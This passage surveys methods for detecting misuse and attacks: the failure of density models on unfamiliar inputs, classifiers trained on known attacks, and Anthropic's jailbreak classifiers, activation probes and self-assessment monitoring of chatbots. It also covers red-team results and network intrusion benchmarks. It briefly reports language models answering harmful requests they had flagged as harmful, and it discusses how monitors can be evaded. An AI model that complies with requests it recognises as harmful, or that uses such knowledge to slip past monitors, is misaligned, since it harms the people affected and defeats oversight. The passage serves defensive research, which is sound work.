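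New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and house numbers averaged 2.39. Bits per dimension is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore assigned a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph from CIFAR-10, the collection it was trained on.

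Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model, and when they trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It persisted when they stopped training early and when they removed the variation in the flow's stretching term, which had at first looked like the cause. The reversal occurs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gives photographs a lower density.

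Newer models have the same problem. Bomatter and colleagues trained a more modern flow on CIFAR-10, and it had an AUROC of 0.105 against images of house numbers. Reversing the score would fix this case but would make detection fail in others, such as images of random noise, which the original density score detects perfectly.

### Explanations for the failure

The density a model assigns to an image depends heavily on how simple the image is. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each was a single flat colour, and the density rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's log-density and its compressed file size was stronger than −0.9. File size alone would have detected unfamiliar images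 about as well as the model did.

An identity explains how this can happen even when the model is accurate. Let P be the distribution of benign data, Q that of attacks, and M the model. The *entropy* H measures how spread out a distribution is, and the *KL divergence* D measures how badly one distribution matches another. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from this formula for the average log-density of benign data minus that of attacks:

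D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

If the model is perfect, D(P‖M) is zero. The difference is then negative whenever the entropy of benign data exceeds that of attacks by more than D(Q‖M), so attacks look more normal on average than benign data.

The attack concentrated at 0 in the one-feature example meets this condition. Benign values had a standard deviation of 1 and attack values 0.01, which gives a mismatch of 4.11 and an entropy difference of −4.61, so the average log-density is 0.5 higher for attacks than for benign requests. With 100 independent features of this kind, this gap grows to 50, while the log-density of benign requests has a standard deviation of about 7. Nearly every attack then looks more normal than nearly every benign request.

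Another explanation is that samples from a high-dimensional distribution can fall far from where its density is highest. In a 1,000-dimensional standard normal distribution, the density is highest at the centre, but samples lie about √1,000, or 32, units away, and almost all are between 29 and 34 units from it. The density there is lower than at the centre by a factor of about e⁵⁰⁰, but samples still fall there because the region has so much more volume.

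Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that images of house numbers have high density under a model trained on CIFAR-10 but lie outside its *typical set*, the region where nearly all its samples fall. They point out that the model never generates anything resembling a house number. Similarly, the image with the highest density under their model trained on images of clothing was entirely black, and that model never generated it.

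Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, blame the single peak of the normal distribution inside the model. Benign data often form clusters, and stretching one peak over two clusters leaves high density between them. On artificial data with two clusters, a region containing almost no benign points had an average log-density of −4.87, close to the −3.25 of benign points. With a two-peaked distribution instead, the region's average fell to −40.11. But the failure on images persisted in models trained on a single type of clothing, so clusters can't be the whole cause.

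*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) extends the earlier point about units to any reversible change of coordinates. If z = f(x) is such a change, the density of z is the density of x divided by |det ∂f/∂x|, the factor by which f stretches volume near x. In the one-feature example, the operator could replace each value with its percentile among benign requests. This loses no information, but every request now has the same density, so even a perfect model can't rank them. Le Lan and Dinh prove that for almost any ranking, some reversible change of coordinates produces it.

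In another example, nearly all the pixels are shades of black, and a few white ones stand out. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer, but their colours occupy only a thousandth as much of the colour space, so the two groups have the same density. A detector using the exact density would therefore miss the white pixels and flag only an inconspicuous dark grey.

Researchers disagree about whether a perfect model would fail on images. As Bomatter and colleagues recount, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the errors come from imperfect models. If no photograph in the benign distribution could be a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels makes the two distributions overlap. Their proof about coordinates does not depend on this question. It remains uncertain how much of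 the failure on real images comes from poor fitting.

### Repairs and their limits

Serrà and colleagues correct the score for complexity. If L(x) is the size of the compressed file in bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where the first term is also in bits per dimension. Suppose a benign photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 5.5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3.0. The photograph scores −2.0 and the house number −0.6, so the house number is now the more suspicious one. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this correction raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. It requires a compressor that suits the data.

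The *typicality test* flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. It computes

|−log p(x) − H|

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 paper applies the test to batches of inputs as well as single ones, and sets the threshold by repeatedly resampling held-out benign data. In the 100-feature example, the test would catch every attack concentrated at 0. The price is that some of the permitted false alarms go to the high-density side, so detection of an attack that shifts one feature by 3 falls from about 5% to 4%. An attack whose density is close to the benign average passes the test, wherever it lies.

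A third repair compares the benign model with a background model:

log p_background(x) − log p(x)

Serrà and colleagues describe a version that Ren and co-authors proposed in 2019, in which the background model learns from randomly altered copies of the benign inputs. Effects common to both models, such as that of a plain background, should cancel. A change of coordinates also cancels, because it divides both densities by the same amount. But the background model is in effect a guess about how attacks are distributed. Le Lan and Dinh prefer this approach because it makes that guess explicit, though the guess may still be wrong.

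In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues retested several of these scores, using one modern flow for each training dataset. All the figures are AUROCs. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits.

| Benign data | Unfamiliar data | Plain density | Complexity correction | Typicality test | Test in noise space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
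| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The older fixes work on the case that made the failure famous but do much worse elsewhere. The complexity correction does worse than plain density in four of the six rows, sometimes far worse than guessing. The typicality test also flags benign photographs with plain backgrounds, because their density is unusually high. Another fix trains five models and treats disagreement among them as a warning sign. It reached only 0.332 on the first row because the models disagreed about equally on familiar and unfamiliar images.

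*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that these repairs all reduce an input to one or a few numbers derived from its likelihood. The method in the last column of the table uses more of what the flow computes. Bomatter and colleagues map each image to the flow's noise space, where the 3,072 values of a benign image should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic tests whether the values have the right distribution, and another tests for correlations among them. The score is whichever statistic is more extreme relative to fresh benign images. The centre of a 1,000-dimensional normal distribution would clearly fail, because all its values are zero.

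This test had the highest AUROC in five of the six rows, but it also needs many values per input, since ten numbers give little evidence of whether they came from a normal distribution. It wrongly flags some benign photographs with large plain areas, which the flow fails to turn into proper noise. Le Lan and Dinh also rule out a general guarantee by proving that a reversible map can leave the overall distribution unchanged while swapping the densities of a benign input and an anomaly. The test's success therefore depends on which maps neural networks happen to learn.

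Kim and Yoon add noise to each input before the flow scores it. They add more noise when the input is less similar to stored benign examples, which raises the entropy of unfamiliar inputs and lowers their density. This restored the expected order on all ten pairs of image collections they tried. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, the flow's only information about the image is the noise level, which the similarity measure sets, so an operator might get much the same benefit from the similarity measure alone.

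Results on images can also depend on how researchers prepare the data. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CelebA was 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged but 0.502 when the larger images were shrunk instead, evidently because it was detecting blur.

### Tables and embeddings

The failure is much rarer in tabular data, which is closer to what network monitors record. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on only one of the 47 datasets, where it was 0.465 and most of the other methods also did worse than guessing. Plain density did better overall than the typicality test, so a fix designed for images can make a tabular detector worse.

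Kim and colleagues say the flow fails on a dataset when most competing methods beat it by more than a chosen margin. No dataset met that definition until they reduced the margin below 0.001. Because the definition is relative, it can miss cases in which every method fails, but the count of AUROCs below 0.5 does not have that weakness.

They attribute the difference to the number of features and the correlations between them. Most of their datasets have fewer than 100 features, compared with 3,072 values in a small image. They also prove that, under certain conditions on entropy and independence, the reversal can grow in proportion to the number of features.

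To check this, they reduced images to their main independent components. When the benign data were photographs from CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and the unfamiliar data were house numbers, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. That is still worse than guessing, so using fewer features weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. When house numbers were the benign data, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.993 to 0.862.

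Embeddings also help with images. The flow did better than the other neural methods on nine of ten datasets of image and text embeddings. But its AUROC on the five text datasets ranged from only 0.50, for film reviews, to 0.76, for news articles. A flow on embeddings may therefore be unable to tell attacks from benign prompts, even if it avoids ranking the attacks as more normal.

### Generative models of activations

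A chatbot operator can also examine the language model's internal computations. As the model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector of *activations* for every token, and these vectors contain information about meaning that may not be obvious from the wording. A novelty detector could learn the distribution of activations on benign prompts and flag prompts whose activations are unusual.

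In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on activations from two Llama models, with about one billion and eight billion parameters. They ran web text through each Llama model and collected a billion vectors from its middle layer, each with 2,048 numbers for the smaller model and 4,096 for the larger. The diffusion model takes a mixture zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε of a real activation z₀ and noise ε, and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise.

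Their diffusion models had between 0.5 and 3.4 billion parameters. Each trained on a single A100, and the longest run took 5.6 days. For the smaller Llama, the loss followed the curve

0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Halving the distance to the floor of 0.52 takes about 60 times as much computation. Better density models of activations are therefore possible, but each improvement costs far more than the last.

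The learned distribution is close to the real one. Luo and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of vectors. For the smaller Llama, the distance was 0.53 between real activations and those generated by the largest diffusion model, and 0.22 between two sets of real activations. The diffusion model trained on the larger Llama's activations also worked, with some loss of accuracy, on a version of Llama tuned for chat. An operator might therefore not have to train a new model after every chatbot update.

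So far, the researchers have used these models to study and steer language models. They suggest that a future use could be to flag activations as unusual when their diffusion loss is high. Other researchers have already used diffusion loss to measure how typical an image is.

This idea has several problems to solve before it becomes a working detector. Luo and colleagues trained their models on web text, so "unusual" would mean unlike web text until the operator retrained them on benign prompts. The activation vectors also have thousands of dimensions, as images do, and simple ones might have a low loss whether or not they come from benign prompts. The operator would need to check for the reversal seen in images before trusting the score.

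The models also score each token separately, so a 200-token prompt produces 200 scores. Suppose the operator set a threshold that 1% of benign tokens exceed, and flagged a prompt whenever any token exceeded it. If the scores were independent, 87% of benign prompts would raise an alarm. To flag only 1% of benign prompts, the operator would need a threshold that about 0.005% of benign tokens exceed. Real scores within a prompt are correlated, so the operator would have to set the threshold from whole benign prompts.

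The detector also takes considerable compute to run. With the 3.4-billion-parameter model and 20 noise draws per token, scoring a million 200-token prompts a day would take about 60 hours of A100 time, compared with about one hour for computing perplexity with a one-billion-parameter language model. Scoring only the last token of each prompt would cut the 60 hours to about 20 minutes, but it would miss any attack that leaves no trace in that token's activations.

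## Building a classifier from known attacks

A density model learns nothing about attacks, so it can rank them as more normal than benign data. Training a supervised classifier directly optimizes the ranking of attacks against benign data, but only for the attacks the operator can supply. Much of the work is therefore finding or making attack examples.

### How training estimates the likelihood ratio

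For each training example, the classifier outputs a number q between 0 and 1. The usual loss is −log q for an attack and −log(1 − q) for a benign request. If a share a of the training examples near some input are attacks, the average loss there is

−a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q equals a. With enough data and a flexible enough model, q therefore approaches the share of attacks among similar training examples. Its log-odds then equal the logarithm of the likelihood ratio plus a constant:

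log(q / (1 − q)) = log(p₁(x) / p₀(x)) + log(s / (1 − s))

Here s is again the share of attacks in the whole training set, which affects only the threshold.

In the one-feature example, with equal numbers of attacks and benign requests, the log-odds are 3x − 4.5. Logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the log-odds, can learn this from a few thousand examples. It gives an attack probability of about 99% at +3, one in 730,000 at −3, and one in 5.9 billion at −6. The classifier's predictions are most confident below −6, even though a million benign training requests would probably include none that low and the known attack never produces such values.

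This happens because the loss is a sum over training examples. A region without examples adds nothing to the loss, so the model's output there depends only on how it extrapolates from other regions. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A classifier is trained on healthy patients and on sick patients with high blood pressure, then is given a patient with very low blood pressure. Few healthy people have such a reading, but even fewer of the known sick patients do, so the ratio of healthy to sick at that reading makes the patient look extremely healthy.

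### Past incidents and red-team exercises

Past incidents are the most realistic source of attack examples because they show what real attackers tried to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards.

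The drawback is selection bias. Anthropic presents these cases as its most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Any collection of incidents also contains only attacks that somebody noticed, so a classifier trained on what an older detector caught may learn to catch and miss the same kinds of attacks.

Many companies never train a classifier on their incidents. Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* that security teams still rely mostly on hand-written rules, because they lack the resources and skills for machine learning. The rules are rigid and need constant manual upkeep, but a team can write one from a single incident, which is too little data to train a classifier.

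An operator can collect new attacks through red-team exercises, paying people to try to break the system and recording their attempts. Unlike old incidents, these attempts target the current defences, and they can expose a weakness before a real attacker finds it. Anthropic runs such a programme on HackerOne, where security researchers submit jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with hacking.

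In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed the design of Anthropic's jailbreak detectors after their red-teaming exposed weaknesses in the previous ones. They also used red-team data to set a threshold, and compared detectors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, all from testers whose work had never been used in training. One person's attempts tend to resemble each other, so a random split would have made the detectors look better than they were.

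However, red-teamers pursue assigned goals. In these exercises, they tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from their attempts about what a fraudster would write.

### Unrelated outliers

An operator with no examples of attacks can use *outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018. This method adds a large collection of unrelated data to the training set and trains the model to treat it as anomalous. Lau and colleagues describe the image version, which uses openly available data as the anomalies. A chatbot operator could do the same with public web text.

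A classifier trained to separate benign requests from outliers estimates the ratio of the outliers' density to the benign density. This is the comparison with a background model described earlier, with the outliers as what Steinwart and colleagues call the reference distribution. The classifier's behavior depends on where the outliers lie. In the one-feature example, suppose they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The ratio then rises with x², so the classifier flags both tails at ±2.58 and catches 66% of the attack at +3. This matches the plain novelty detector because these outliers contain no information about the direction of the attack.

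Using real data as outliers, instead of uniform random points, helps when there are many features. In a high-dimensional space, almost all uniform random points are too far from benign data to help the classifier learn the boundary. Real photographs of other subjects, or real prompts from another service, are close enough to help. But these outliers are still ordinary data, so outlier exposure gives a low anomaly score to a jailbreak that resembles the operator's own traffic more than it resembles web text.

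### Synthetic points added to real attacks

Lau and colleagues combine known attacks with uniform synthetic points, and their formula covers a range of detectors between the classifier and the novelty detector. Let h₁ be the density of benign data relative to the uniform distribution, and h₋ the density of known attacks. The attack class in training becomes the mixture

h₂ = w·h₋ + (1 − w)

where w is the share of real attacks in it. The detector treats x as benign when h₁(x)/h₂(x) is above a threshold. With w at 1 this is an ordinary classifier. With w at 0 the denominator is constant, which leaves the novelty detector. Anywhere in between, h₂ can't fall below 1 − w, so the ratio no longer explodes in regions that the known attacks avoid. The patient with low blood pressure now counts as anomalous.

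In the one-feature example, with w set to one half and the synthetic points spread between −10 and +10, the cut-offs at a 1% false-positive rate are −3.10 and +2.36. The detector catches 74% of the known attack at +3 and 46% of the unseen one at −3. Dividing the false alarms by hand earlier, with 0.9% in the upper tail and 0.1% in the lower, gave the same result. By choosing w, the operator expresses how likely they think an unfamiliar attack is.

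The synthetic points also make the problem easier to learn. If benign data and known attacks occupy regions that touch without overlapping, the ideal output jumps from one extreme to the other at the border. A neural network computes a continuous function, so it must be badly wrong somewhere near the jump, and the usual guarantees fail. Adding uniform points smooths the target. Lau and colleagues prove that the excess error then shrinks at the same rate that Zhou and colleagues found for benign data and synthetic points alone, except that n in the formula is now the smallest of the numbers of benign examples, known attacks and synthetic points. If an operator has only 50 labelled attacks, adding a million benign requests does not improve the guarantee.

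They tested the idea on five datasets: network traffic, two medical tables, photographs of manufactured goods and harmful text. In each case they trained on benign data plus one type of anomaly, with as many synthetic points as real examples, and tested mostly on the other types. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all detection rates. Random guessing scores the share of anomalies in the test set. These are the results on NSL-KDD, a standard collection of network connections:

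| Training | Denial of service | Probing | Remote access | Privilege escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.007 |
| Plain classifier | 0.345 | 0.180 | 0.543 | 0.609 |
| With synthetic points | 0.793 | 0.649 | 0.609 | 0.486 |

The plain classifier did worse than guessing on denial-of-service and probing attacks, which it had not seen in training. This is the same error as in the blood-pressure example, and adding synthetic points removed most of it. (The paper's text and results are inconsistent about which of the other two attack families was the known one.) Across all five datasets, synthetic points improved results on 19 of 24 unknown categories and five of seven known ones. Many of the gains on photographs were tiny because the plain classifier was already close to perfect on them.

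The size of the gain on NSL-KDD is a little surprising, given how uniform points behave in many dimensions. In the 100-feature example with w at one half, an ideal detector would raise an alarm because of the synthetic points only if the sum of squares exceeded about 420. Benign requests average 100, so a change in a single feature would have to be about 18 standard deviations to reach that threshold, and that is outside the range of the synthetic points. A real network, however, has to fit a fairly smooth function to benign data in one place and synthetic points far away, so it probably treats much of the empty space between them as suspicious. There is no mathematical guarantee that this will happen on other data.

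### Examples generated from a written policy

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a better generator for text than a uniform distribution. They start with a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permissible content, and use it to guide the generation of synthetic training data. They vary these examples automatically to make the classifier harder to evade, and add large pools of benign text to keep false positives down. When a new threat appears, they can change the constitution and generate new data without waiting for incidents.

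Their system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response as it appeared. It refused 0.38% of production traffic, which would be 3,800 requests a day in the million-request service, and added 23% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues wanted to reduce both figures and fix the weaknesses that red-teaming had found. They replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt, then made it cheaper to run.

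First they had a small classifier screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient processing, this cut the computation by a factor of 5.4. They then replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations that the chatbot has already computed, which cut it by roughly another factor of eight. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. In the final system, the probe scores every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. For those exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

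A probe that scores every token can flag a harmless prompt because of a single odd token, as described earlier for diffusion models of activations. Cunningham and colleagues average the log-odds over 16 tokens in training, so that only a sustained run of suspicious tokens produces a high score. They also weight the loss towards the tokens that look most harmful. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so without this weighting the probe would learn to give high scores to the harmless openings of conversations that later turn harmful. On the recorded jailbreaks, the best probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks at a threshold that refused 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat.

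The measure of robustness was the number of high-risk vulnerabilities. An attack counted as one if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, with each of those answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Production traffic refused | Compute, relative to the previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
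| Previous generation, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Prompt and response read together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system clearly costs less. If the rebuilt version of the old system added the same 23% to the cost of running the chatbot as the original did, the final system adds less than 1%. Refusals fell by less than the headline drop from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the rebuilt version refused only 0.073%.

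The robustness figures are based on few vulnerabilities. At the old system's rate, testers would be expected to find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, which is better evidence of an improvement. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in detail. The paid testers found no such attack on the third system in the table either, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

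A refusal rate of 0.05% would be 500 refusals a day in the million-request service. Even if those included all 100 attacks, the other 400 would be mistakes. That is four mistakes per attack caught, compared with more than 100 at a 1% false-positive rate, and it shows how much precise training data can help when the policy is narrow.

Testing a classifier on synthetic data can overstate its performance if it was also trained on synthetic data. Anthropic reports that, in a preliminary test on synthetic data, a classifier detected 94.8% of questions about nuclear weapons with no false positives. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.05%, a developer needs to test about 6,000 benign examples that resemble what real users write and get no false alarms.

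No policy can settle how to label some requests, because a company checking its own program for flaws may send the same request as a thief looking for a way in. The likelihood ratio of that request is close to 1, and more training examples won't change that, so Anthropic has to decide which error it prefers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at hacking, and accepted that the classifiers would still block some benign uses.

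### How many labelled attacks it takes

Even a few labelled attacks may be worth using. The best-known evidence is *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), which compares 30 algorithms on 57 datasets in 98,436 experiments. Fourteen of the algorithms used no labels, seven combined a few labelled anomalies with unlabelled data, and nine were ordinary supervised classifiers. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most of the seven did better than the best algorithm that used no labels.

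Labeling 1% of the anomalies yields very few labels. The researchers cut the larger datasets to 10,000 rows, and in the median dataset 5% of rows were anomalies. A dataset with that size and share has 500 anomalies, so 1% is at most five. In the million-request service, 1% of a month's attacks would be 30, about as many as a few analysts might confirm.

Two features of *ADBench*'s design favour labels. First, the algorithms without labels learned from data that could contain anomalies, not from clean benign data. Wei and Armanfard's more recent tests, which also found that labels help, suggest that such contamination makes detection considerably worse, so a novelty detector trained on clean data is probably harder to beat than the ones in *ADBench*. Second, the labelled anomalies generally came from the same mixture as the test anomalies. Neither set of experiments shows that five labels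 help against a kind of attack missing from the mixture.

In a separate test, Han and colleagues fitted a model to the normal rows of each dataset and used it to create four kinds of artificial anomaly. The first kind was scattered more widely around the normal clusters, the second was uniform over the whole range, and the third formed clusters of its own. In the fourth, each feature looked normal by itself but the usual relations between features were gone. For some kinds, the best unsupervised algorithm beat even the fully supervised ones. But no unsupervised algorithm was significantly better than the others overall, so an operator gets this benefit only by knowing which kind of anomaly to expect.

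How an algorithm uses its labels also matters. Deep SAD, which *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* introduced, still scores inputs as a novelty detector does. A neural network maps each input to a point, and the score is the point's squared distance d from a fixed centre. An unlabelled or benign example adds d to the loss, so training pulls it towards the centre. *Supplementary Material for ADBench* explains that a labelled attack adds the inverse, 1/d, so training pushes it away. An attack at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 10 to the loss, while one at 10 adds only 0.1.

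On the NSL-KDD data, Lau and colleagues found that Deep SAD scored 0.899 on denial of service and 0.871 on probing, well above their classifier with synthetic points. On privilege escalation, Deep SAD scored 0.058, against 0.609 for the plain classifier. Adding synthetic points made Deep SAD worse on three of the four attack families, presumably because it already treats distance from benign data as suspicious. A few labels can improve a detector without making it good at detecting every type of attack, so the operator still has to decide which attacks matter most.

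### Language models that judge from instructions

An operator can use a general language model as a detector without supplying any attack examples, by giving it a request and asking whether the request is harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that this worked much better than specialised commercial detectors. Those products recognised some known jailbreak patterns, but their detection rates were sometimes close to zero on a new technique, or even on a harmful question asked directly. The language models still answered some of the requests they had identified as harmful, up to 30% for Claude 3.7 and more than half for Mistral Large.

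But running a second large model over every conversation takes a lot of computation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, avoid this at Anthropic by asking the model that has just replied. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason. The intermediate results for the whole conversation are still in memory, so the computer only has to process the instruction and a few words of output. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, this adds less than 2% to the computation.

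On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another model. If the stronger classifier caught 90% of real attacks, and self-assessment caught 78% of those, self-assessment's true detection rate could be anywhere from 70% to 80%, depending on how many of the remaining attacks it caught. Some of the "false positives" could also be real attacks.

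A 1% false-positive rate would swamp the million-request service with about 10,000 false alarms a day. Anthropic deals with this by counting alarms per customer. 凤凰网 reports that the company groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety staff. If a customer has 20 harmless conversations a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a flag, the chance of three or more flags is about one in 1,000. A customer with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly get more than three. Real errors are not independent, since a security researcher might set off the alarm all day. Anthropic can add a note to the instruction to exempt approved work. In one investigation, the method found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

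The assessment is less effective at blocking attacks as they happen. When the researchers used it this way, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网. Attackers who see a request blocked learn which wording triggered the block and can try another, but a silent flag gives them no such feedback.

Self-assessment involves training on attack examples. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read Anthropic's safety rules and wrote example assessments, which Claude learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct format, categories and priorities. As in the constitutional method, a written policy and a language model supply the labels. But when the researchers removed all examples of either hacking or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing category hardly fell, which would not be expected of an ordinary classifier.

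The likely explanation is that the model had already learned about fraud from its pretraining text, and the later examples mostly trained it to report what it could already recognize. Self-assessment is therefore neither novelty detection nor supervised classification. It doesn't flag a request for being unlike benign data, so a strange but harmless question can pass. It also doesn't depend only on labelled attacks, because much of what it treats as harmful comes from pretraining and a written policy. Calling an attack category "unseen" therefore means less than it did for the one-feature classifier, since a category missing from the labelled examples may still have appeared in the pretraining text, and nobody has a list of the attacks that text left out. Across four models, detection at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest, as expected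 if detection depends on general knowledge.

The method has weaknesses that neither a density model nor a simple classifier shares. Claude inherits the blind spots of the model that taught it. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, also points out that even a limited moderation model, if separate, has not been exposed to the messages that persuaded the chatbot. Self-assessment relies on the same model right after the attacker has persuaded it.

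## Comparing the two on unseen network attacks

A network classifier trained from scratch, unlike a language model, has been exposed only to the attacks in its training set, so researchers can make an attack new to it by leaving that attack out.

### The held-out-family test

Most of these experiments work on *flows*. A flow is a row of numbers that summarises one network connection, such as its duration, its packet counts and the gaps between packets. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used a corrected version of CICIDS2017, five days of recorded traffic from a simulated network under attack. The test has six steps:

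1. Remove one attack family, such as port scans, from the training data.
2. Train the classifier on benign flows and the remaining families.
3. Score benign flows that were not used for training, and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceed it.
4. Measure how many flows from the removed family exceed the threshold, and check the false-positive rate on another set of benign flows.
5. Put the family back, remove the next one and start again.
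6. Repeat everything with several random seeds, which change the sampled flows and the model's starting state.

A novelty detector trains only once per seed, because it sees no attack family during training. Zaro's four classifiers, six families and five seeds required 120 training runs. The whole experiment, including other tests, took 76 minutes on one modest graphics processor, so computing time is rarely a good reason to skip this test.

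A held-out attack family is an imperfect stand-in for a real unknown attack. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) points out that a "zero-day" attack exploits a newly found vulnerability but may not produce a new traffic pattern. An attacker might use a new exploit and then scan the network in a familiar way, or hide the exploit in a web request of ordinary size. Testing on a held-out family measures only how well a detector catches new behaviour. Slightly altered copies of known attacks are a worse stand-in, since Zaro's classifiers caught over 90% of them while missing most flows from several held-out families.

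### Three studies with different winners

Laskov, Düssel and colleagues (2005), in *Learning intrusion detection*, compared seven supervised methods with four unsupervised ones on KDD Cup 1999, built from two DARPA evaluations. They trained the classifiers on attacks from the 1998 evaluation and tested them on 17 attack types new in 1999. On known attacks, the best classifier caught 95% at a 1% false-positive rate. On the new ones, every classifier did much worse, and the unsupervised methods were about as accurate. Because unsupervised methods also need no labels, Laskov and colleagues preferred them where new attacks are likely.

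Xu and Liu (2025), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, reported that novelty detection clearly outperformed supervised classification on the original CICIDS2017 data. They held three attack types out of training together: slowloris and Slowhttptest, which tie up a web server with very slow requests, and Bot, which is traffic from hijacked computers. A one-class support vector machine caught 8,623 of the 13,261 unseen attacks, while a convolutional neural network caught 2,591 and a simpler neural network 2,321.

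Zaro found the opposite order at a 1% false-positive rate. The best of the four classifiers was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. The others were a convolutional network, a small transformer and XGBoost, which also combines decision trees but builds each one to correct the errors of those before it. The two novelty detectors, an isolation forest and an autoencoder, were trained only on benign flows. The table shows the percentage of each unseen attack family that each detector caught, averaged over five seeds.

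| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Distributed DoS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
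| Web attack | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
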